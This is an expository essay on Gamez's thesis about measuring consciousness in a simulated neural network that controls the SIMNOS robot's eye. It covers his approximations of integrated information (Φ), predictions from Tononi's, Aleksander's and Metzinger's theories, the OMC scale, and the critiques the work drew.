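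Seed expansion was still too slow, so Gamez tested only a limited number of divisions for each size of part. He took them in a fixed order because random selection would have needed more processing. Testing so few divisions usually makes Φ too high, because the search can miss the weakest link and use a stronger one instead. It can also make Φ too low by sending the expansion in a worse direction. Gamez considered testing only divisions into equal halves, an approximation suggested by Tononi and Sporns that is ten times faster. He rejected it after one expansion in which the weakest link was between equal halves only 40% of the time.

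He also set a maximum size and discarded any group that grew beyond it. The Inhibition layer has 25 neurons, but its analysis took 3.5 days because every seed grew to the limit of 150 neurons. To cover larger groups, Gamez calculated Φ for whole layers and combinations of layers with up to 700 neurons. He called these clusters rather than complexes because he had not ruled out that they were part of a larger subset with a higher Φ.

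Gamez changed how the calculation handles connection weights. Tononi and Sporns rescale the connections into each neuron so that they add up to 0.5. Gamez objected that two neurons joined by a connection of 0.00001, which hardly affect each other, would then appear to have a connection of 0.5. He instead multiplied all the weights in the network by a single factor, which preserved their relative strengths and was small enough to keep the total input to every neuron below 1. He also made negative weights positive, arguing that a connection passes on information whether it excites or inhibits.

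To save memory, Gamez included only the connections within the group he was testing. As Tononi and Sporns point out, one half of a group can also influence the other indirectly, through the rest of the network. He assumed that this indirect effect was small.

Gamez tested the program on six networks of eight neurons that Tononi and Sporns had analysed. Its values of Φ agreed closely with theirs, and it found the complex with the highest Φ for every neuron. It also reported five false complexes. In one network it listed a pair of neurons with a Φ of 19.1 as a complex, although the pair lay inside the whole network, which had a Φ of 73.9. In another it missed a genuine complex of all eight neurons because four pairs within it had slightly higher Φ. Neither error mattered much to him, because he needed only the complex with the highest Φ for each neuron.

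The test supports the basic method but provides little evidence about the approximations. Gamez had turned off the limits on divisions and failed attempts for these small networks, but he needed those limits for the large one. A network of eight neurons also has few neurons outside a given group that could carry indirect effects.

### The best complex Gamez found

The main complex in Gamez's results has 91 neurons, about half a percent of the network, and a Φ of 103. It contains all of the Inhibition layer, most of the Emotion layer, and small numbers of neurons from several other layers. Every other complex or cluster he found overlapped with it.

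Gamez then took ten neurons at random from each of the larger layers and looked up their best complexes. For neurons in Vision Input and the Sensorimotor layers, these complexes typically had 29 to 31 members and a Φ between 75 and 93, and they always included neurons from Inhibition. Inhibition alone has a Φ of 77.3. Motor Cortex has 16 times as many neurons and many internal connections, but its Φ is only 17.9.

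Gamez attributed the importance of the Inhibition layer to its internal connections and its many strong connections to Vision Input and Motor Output. In the behaviour experiment, this layer does little more than switch vision and movement on and off, but Φ depends on the effects the layer's neurons could have if each fired independently, whether or not they do so in practice.

Some groups that grew from Motor Output and took in Inhibition reached a Φ of 129 before they passed the size limit, compared with 103 for the 91-neuron group. The main complex is by definition the subset with the highest Φ, so if 129 is correct, the 91-neuron group isn't the main complex. But both figures may be too high, because Gamez tested few of the possible divisions. He also expected that swapping some of the complex's neurons for others with similar connections would produce a different complex with a similar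 Φ. Inhibition's central role is more certain than the complex's exact membership, because Inhibition appears in complexes grown from seeds in many different layers.

### Objections to the measure

Seth and colleagues (2006), in *Theories and measures of consciousness*, showed that a very simple network can have an arbitrarily high Φ. In their example, neuron number $j$ sends every neuron a signal of $+2^j$ or $-2^j$, depending on whether its own state is positive or negative. The signal from the last neuron outweighs all the others combined, so within two steps every neuron has the same value and the network stops changing. The network has only two such resting states, however many neurons it contains, yet with $n$ neurons its Φ is $n$ bits. When random signals replace the output of some of the neurons, each pattern of signals gives the receiving neurons a different total, which distinguishes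 that pattern from every other.

Seth and colleagues then described the same network by recording only whether each neuron's state was positive or negative. The network behaved identically, but its Φ could no longer exceed 2 bits, however many neurons it had. Tononi had proposed using whatever scale of space and time gives the highest Φ. Seth and colleagues replied that this rule cannot determine which description to use if Φ has no upper limit. Their objection applies to Gamez's results, because he used a formula for continuous signals to analyse neurons that send identical spikes.

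They also objected that Φ is static. Gamez calculated it from the connection weights, so the main complex would have a Φ of 103 whether the eye was moving, the network was in its imagination mode or no neuron was firing. Such a measure cannot distinguish a conscious brain from an unconscious one with the same connections. Using recorded activity can avoid this problem. Gamez cites Lee and colleagues (2007), who applied Tononi and Sporns's method to electrical recordings from eight sites on the head and found greater capacity for integration in one frequency band (gamma) when people were conscious. This is evidence that something related to Φ changes with consciousness, but it comes from a network of eight points and does not show whether a high Φ produces experience.

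Gamez took the criticisms as signs that the method was at an early stage. He suggested recording his network while it interacted with the world and measuring the information that actually passed between its parts. Reeke, another critic, doubted that a single number would be enough. In Rockefeller University's *Measuring awareness is not as simple as a single number*, he recommended studying development and learning as well as a network's static properties. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2025) gives his doubt some support by describing three pairs of logic gates that have the same integrated information on one common measure but work in radically different ways.

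### How Φ has changed

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, made Φ depend on the state a system is in. They began with how far the present state narrows down the states that could have led to it:

$$ei(x_1)=H(\text{all possible earlier states})-H(\text{earlier states that could lead to }x_1)$$

In *Iconic Training and Effective Information*, Aleksander and Gamez (2009) measured effective information in a network of 9,604 on-off neurons that they had trained to settle into one of four pictures of famous faces. The network has $2^{9604}$ possible states. If a quarter of them, $2^{9602}$, lead to each face, arriving at a face generates $9604-9602=2$ bits, which is very little for a network of this size. When they cut the connections per neuron from 32 to six, two of the faces merged into one, and arriving at the merged face generated 1 bit. To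 get from effective information to Φ, Balduzzi and Tononi compared the information the whole system generates with the information its parts generate separately, again at the weakest division.

The 2008 version of Φ partly answered the objection that Φ is static, but it was no easier to compute. In *Accuracy and performance of the state-based Φ and liveliness measures of information integration* (2011), Gamez and Aleksander tested an alternative, liveliness, which uses the causal relationships between neurons to locate the areas of greatest integration. On test networks, liveliness approximated the 2008 measure reasonably well for some patterns of connection, and it scaled far better to larger networks. Its accuracy on other patterns remained a problem for using it on a network like the one that controlled SIMNOS.

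The definition has since moved further from the one Gamez used. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which set out the third version of the theory, considers both the past states that could have caused the present one and the future states it could bring about. It measures how much cutting a mechanism into parts changes the probabilities of these past and future states. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023), the value for a given cut is the smaller of the losses on the cause and effect sides. *System Integrated Information* (2023) describes the cuts, which can sever a part's inputs, outputs or both. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (2026) keeps this framework and adds a term for how many different states are available to the system.

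The 2003 formula adds the two directions together instead of taking the smaller side, so influence in one direction is enough to give a positive Φ. Tononi's 2004 paper includes a chain of four elements, each affecting only the next, with a Φ of 10 bits. Under the 2023 definition the chain scores zero, because nothing in it affects the first element. Some of the groups in Gamez's network would also score zero. He found complexes with a Φ of 57 that joined neurons in Motor Output to neurons in Inhibition, but Motor Output has no connections back to Inhibition.

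## Predictions from three theories of consciousness

No instrument detects experience directly, so researchers rely on behaviour, such as a person describing what they see or a trained monkey pulling a lever. SIMNOS could not report anything, so Gamez could only take theories that others had developed on humans and animals and work out which of the network's states would be conscious if each theory were true. He could not check these predictions, but hoped that researchers could one day compare such predictions with what robots report about themselves.

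### What experiments can and cannot test

A correlate of consciousness is a feature that is present exactly when an experience is. Gamez divided possible correlates into two types according to whether changing them can change behaviour. Type II correlates, such as activity in a particular brain area, can affect behaviour, so experimenters can disrupt that activity with a magnetic pulse and ask the person what they experience. Type I correlates, such as the brain's material, size or temperature, could in principle change without any change in behaviour.

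He explained the difference with a well-known thought experiment. Damage to one region of the cortex left a real patient unable to see motion, so that tea looked frozen as she poured it. In the thought experiment, surgeons replace this region in a healthy person with a silicon chip that performs exactly the same functions. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person goes on describing moving objects. They may still experience motion, or the experience may have vanished. Nobody could tell which, not even the person with the chip, because their memories and beliefs about the experience would also be unchanged.

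The philosopher John Searle thought that such a patient might notice the loss but feel forced to go on describing motion. Gamez replied that a patient who noticed the loss could remember it and mention it later, but the thought experiment rules out any such change in function. The philosopher David Chalmers objected that if experience could disappear without affecting speech, the two would be only very loosely connected. Gamez pointed to people with Anton's syndrome, who are blind but insist that they can see. This comparison only partly supports him, because doctors can discover these patients' blindness by testing their sight, whereas the chip would pass every test.

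Gamez also counted a feature as type I if losing it would destroy the ability to remember or report experiences. Some forms of integration between brain areas may be type I for this reason. If the visual cortex lost contact with the rest of the brain, reports of seeing would stop whether or not visual experience continued. This complicates his classification of Tononi's theory as testable, along with Aleksander's and Metzinger's, because a loss of integration might end an experience or only the reports of it.

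### The OMC scale

No experiment can settle whether a simulated neuron is as good as a living one, but anyone who assesses a machine has to take some view. For this purpose Gamez devised the ordinal machine consciousness (OMC) scale, which ranks systems by how closely their type I features resemble those of a human brain. Each feature receives a weight between 0.1 and 1, and the weights are multiplied together. The network scored as follows:

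| Feature | The network | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size | In the same category as a brain | 1 |
| Speed | In the category for ten times faster or slower | 0.55 |
| Arrangement of neurons | Biologically inspired | 1 |
| What produces the neurons | Computer code | 0.1 |
| Parallel operation | Some functions run at the same moment | 0.55 |
| Signals | Digital | 0.1 |
| Molecules and atoms | Not simulated | 0.1 |

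The product is about 0.0003. Many possible machines share the same product, which leaves 192 positions on the scale, and the network came 111th. Gamez converted the position into a rating between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1+192-111}{192}\approx0.43$$

The rating only ranks systems, so a system rated 0.8 is not twice as conscious as one rated 0.4. It doesn't mean that the network was 43% as conscious as a person or had a 43% chance of being conscious. The rating also doesn't show whether a system is conscious at a given moment, since a person in dreamless sleep still rates 1.

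The scale models what people would judge, but Gamez did not have the resources to survey anyone, and he described his choice of weights as somewhat arbitrary. He designed it for systems that match the behaviour of a human or another creature accepted as conscious, and wrote that ratings of existing machines would apply only once they had developed that far. This network only moves an eye, which is far short of that, so its rating of 0.43 is hypothetical even as a guess about people's opinions.

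### Describing the states of a machine

Synthetic phenomenology is the attempt to describe the conscious states that an artificial system might have. Ordinary words can mislead here because they come from human experience. A robot may have a state that responds to yellow light without experiencing yellow as people do. Giving the light's wavelength is more precise but doesn't describe the experience.

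Gamez therefore wrote his descriptions in XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with tags. His software produced one file for each time step, with an entry for every firing neuron. Each entry gives the OMC rating, the neuron's complex and its Φ, the inputs and outputs the neuron represents, and a prediction from each theory. XML can record the relationships among thousands of states, and other programs can search it. Using it also requires fewer assumptions about what the states are like.

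The files still contain human labels. Gamez tagged every neuron in Vision Input "Red / blue visual input" and added the wavelengths 700 and 450 nanometres, so a reader has to look up the neuron's number to tell red from blue. The wavelengths are also a convention, because no light entered SIMNOS's simulated eye. Gamez admitted that such large files are almost impossible to read, and suggested using virtual reality to show an observer what the system was predicted to experience.

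The theories can differ widely on the same neuron. In one of Gamez's sample entries, a neuron that responds to both vision and eye movement scores 0 on Tononi's theory, 0.99 on Aleksander's (where the maximum is about 1), and 75.1 on Metzinger's (where the score is a value of Φ).

Gamez used a recording of steps 13,100 to 14,004, called Analysis Run 1, to see how the predictions changed as the network worked. A red object moves in and out of view until a blue one appears at step 13,503. Soon afterwards the network enters its imagination mode. It predicts a view of something blue at step 13,745, then a view of something red at step 13,945, which ends the search. The real red object comes into view about 20 steps later. For a second recording, Gamez disconnected the layers and made 5% of the neurons fire at random, to show which parts of the network could be conscious if they became active.

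### Tononi: conscious, but of nothing

On Tononi's theory, only the main complex is conscious, and its Φ is the amount of consciousness. Gamez also counted any independent complex with at least half the Φ of the main one, because it seemed arbitrary to him to call one of two separate complexes with similar Φ conscious and the other completely unconscious. The network had no other complex that qualified, so the prediction covers only the 91 neurons of the main complex, which had a Φ of 103.

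During Analysis Run 1, the only neurons in this complex that fired were in the Emotion and Inhibition layers, where Gamez had found no neurons that represented an input or output. He concluded that the network would have been conscious during the run, but not conscious *of* anything.

That conclusion depends on Gamez's method and assumptions as well as Tononi's theory. Gamez's pairwise comparison of neurons could have missed a link between Emotion and the colours in view. He also assumed that a state gets its content from its connection with the outside world, whereas Tononi held that the relationships within a complex determine what an experience is like. Gamez acknowledged in a footnote that Tononi's view might lead to a different prediction. In *Consciousness*, a later account of the theory, Tononi and Koch (2015) add that silent neurons in a complex contribute to experience just as firing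 ones do. If so, Gamez was wrong to leave out the inactive neurons among the 91.

Gamez was more concerned that several complexes in the network shared neurons and had similar values of Φ. He doubted that only the complex with the highest Φ should count as conscious. He suggested merging overlapping complexes and drawing the boundary of consciousness where Φ changes sharply.

### Aleksander: colours in an outside world

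By the time of the analysis, Aleksander had come to treat depiction as the most important of his five requirements. Gamez judged that the network met all five in at least a minimal way, but he used only depiction to decide which neurons were conscious. A neuron counts if it shares mutual information with both vision and eye position, and the smaller of the two values is its amount of consciousness:

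$$\text{amount}=\min(I_{\text{vision}},\,I_{\text{eye}})$$

He chose the minimum because a neuron that responds strongly to vision and hardly at all to eye position works more like a photograph than a depiction. Suppose one neuron has values of 1,000 and 0.1, and another has 10 and 10. Adding the values would favour the first neuron, and multiplying them would tie the two at 100. Taking the minimum gives 0.1 for the first and 10 for the second, so the balanced neuron ranks higher.

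Only the two Sensorimotor layers qualify as conscious on this theory. In Analysis Run 1, the network would have experienced red in the top left of its visual field, and occasionally an imagined patch of blue, as parts of a world outside itself. But it could not have distinguished imagining from seeing, because the Sensorimotor layers respond the same way to predicted and real colours, and the layers that switch the imagination mode on and off are not conscious. Gamez thought that a memory of which scene was real, or a fainter image during imagination, might solve the problem.

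Gamez's definition is looser than Aleksander's idea. The monkey cells in Aleksander's example need both kinds of information at once, whereas either the image or the eye command can fire a Sensorimotor neuron in Gamez's network without the other. Such a neuron meets the definition because it shares information with each source separately, but its firing does not indicate where the eye is pointing when it sees red. Gamez accepted that the network had no cells of Aleksander's kind. He suggested that the visual and motor layers might depict the world together, but his definition applies only to individual neurons.

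### Metzinger: almost the whole network

Three of Metzinger's eleven constraints on conscious experience make up his minimal form of consciousness. The system must integrate its information into a single model of the world, it must have a "window of presence" in which events appear to happen now, and its model must be transparent. Gamez used Φ to measure the integration. For the window of presence he looked for recurrent layers, whose neurons excite one another and so can keep a trace of recent events. A neuron counts as conscious if its highest-Φ complex includes any part of the recurrent layers Motor Cortex, Emotion or Inhibition, and the Φ of that complex is the predicted amount of consciousness.

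Gamez left out transparency because he had no direct way to identify it. The network has no sensors that monitor its own neurons, so he saw no reason to think it less transparent than a brain. But Metzinger says that almost nothing is known about how the brain achieves transparency, so this argument gives little reason to believe that the network had it.

Almost every neuron passed the test, so by this theory the network would have been conscious of all its active visual and motor information in Analysis Run 1. The test is very easy to pass because one recurrent neuron qualifies its entire complex. Motor Output neurons qualify because they share complexes with Inhibition neurons, although they send no signals to other layers and retain no information about the past. Gamez noted that applying more of the constraints would change the result. For example, requiring conscious states to be active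 offline would exclude Vision Input and Motor Output.

### Did the network choose where to look?

Gamez asked whether the network had conscious control of the eye, meaning that it consciously planned a movement and then carried it out at once. On Tononi's theory it almost never did, because the neurons that selected and started movements were nearly all either outside the main complex or silent. On Aleksander's theory, the network chose and started each movement unconsciously, then consciously experienced the result. Metzinger's theory was the only one on which the network chose consciously, because the neurons that proposed positions, predicted the views and responded to them all counted as part of its consciousness.

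The behaviour is identical under all three theories, so watching the eye turn from blue to red cannot show which theory is right or whether any experience accompanied the movement.

### The claim about SIMNOS

At the end of the thesis, Gamez wrote that he could reasonably claim to have created "an extremely limited form of consciousness for SIMNOS". His grounds were that the network behaved in a way associated with consciousness, that it had some of the cognitive characteristics of consciousness, and that all three theories predicted it was conscious.

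The theories agree less than they seem to. During Analysis Run 1, Tononi's theory predicted conscious neurons in Emotion and Inhibition, and Aleksander's predicted them in the Sensorimotor layers, so the two had no conscious neuron in common. Metzinger's overlapped with both because it included nearly everything. It also used the same approximate values of Φ as Tononi's, so those two theories' predictions are not independent.

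Gamez held that no list of testable correlates could be enough to predict consciousness in a machine, because an untestable correlate, such as living tissue, might also be necessary. At most, his results support the claim that the network was conscious if one of these theories is true, he translated that theory correctly, and a simulation can be conscious.

The translations are open to doubt because each reduces a rich theory to one or two measurements. Gamez called his versions of Aleksander's and Metzinger's theories a first attempt. He argued that precise definitions are useful even when crude, because researchers can find the mistakes and eventually reject theories whose predictions fail. This is a good reason to use the method, but not to trust its first results.

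Gamez designed the network around Aleksander's requirements, partly to make consciousness more likely, so the positive result on that theory mainly confirms that he built what he intended. The results from the other two theories are less circular, because he did not design the network to have a particular main complex.

Gamez considered calibration the urgent problem. Nobody had measured Φ for a waking human brain, so it was impossible to tell whether a Φ of 103 was large or negligible. His measure of depiction had the same problem. He compared the missing standard to the platinum bar that once defined the metre, and suggested starting with realistic simulations of brain tissue.

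Without such a standard, it is hard to answer an objection that Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner raised in *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007). They argued that a tiny network can meet the conditions of each current model of consciousness, yet few people would call that network conscious. If the condition is recurrence, two neurons that excite each other are enough. Nine neurons can satisfy a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. They concluded that the models describe things that may be necessary for consciousness but are not sufficient.

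Gamez replied that better measurement would help, since a tiny network might have only a tiny amount of consciousness. This reply works only if the measure stays low for tiny networks. The nine-neuron example was designed so that it would not, because giving each neuron more possible states raises the network's complexity without adding neurons. The example concerns an older measure than Φ, but Φ has a similar weakness when neurons carry continuous signals, as Gamez's calculation assumed.

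### Simulated neurons and physical computers

The later form of Tononi's own theory poses a more direct challenge. Tononi and Koch hold that a system's consciousness depends on how its physical parts affect one another, so what a computer's program represents makes no difference. They conclude that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing", even if it ran a faithful simulation of a human brain.

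Gamez's simulated neurons were numbers in memory that a processor updated in turn. Under the later theory, a Φ of 103 describes the network's wiring diagram, not the computer running it, so the Tononi prediction for SIMNOS fails. This objection doesn't rule out silicon in general, so a chip with physical neurons connected in the same pattern would need its own analysis.

Gamez treated the firing of simulated neurons as the network's mental states, but recognised that he could have examined the processor or memory instead. He recommended analysing the system at several of these levels to understand how a simulation differs from a physical network. His OMC scale gives a system a lower rating for being simulated but does not rule out consciousness, because he thought no test could settle whether a simulation can be conscious. Tononi and Koch derive their answer from their theory, so it is only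 as well supported as the theory.

Gamez later became more sceptical too. Gamez, in *Are Information or Data Patterns Correlated with Consciousness?*, examined the idea that a pattern of information could be linked to consciousness whatever material carried it. To prove this, researchers would have to show three things:

- The link does not depend on how an observer chooses to describe the brain.
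- The pattern is absent from the unconscious brain under every possible description.
- The link holds whatever physical structure carries the pattern.

The second condition is especially hard to meet because there may be endless ways to extract data from a brain. Researchers can record when each neuron fires, but also its temperature or its distance from the North Pole, and any of these sets of numbers might contain the pattern. Researchers might be able to support the third condition if the same pattern moved naturally from one structure to another, such as from neurons to the surrounding glial cells, while the experience stayed the same. Gamez called the prospects for proof "bleak" and recommended looking for patterns in particular physical structures. He thought measures like Φ might still help find patterns of neural activity that go with consciousness.

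Gamez also concluded that theories linking consciousness to computations alone, like those linking it to information alone, do not meet his requirements for a scientific theory. Theories linking it to patterns in particular materials do meet his requirements.

This removes most of the support for the claim about SIMNOS. If the correlate of consciousness is a pattern in living neurons, finding the same pattern in simulated ones gives no basis for predictions about experience. Gamez now also noted that a computer's reports are not generally accepted as measurements of consciousness, which weakens the hope that robots would one day confirm such predictions by describing their own states. His method of turning a theory into a definition and applying it neuron by neuron does not depend on the claim about SIMNOS. Researchers could use it on recordings from the brains of human subjects, who can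 say what they experienced.
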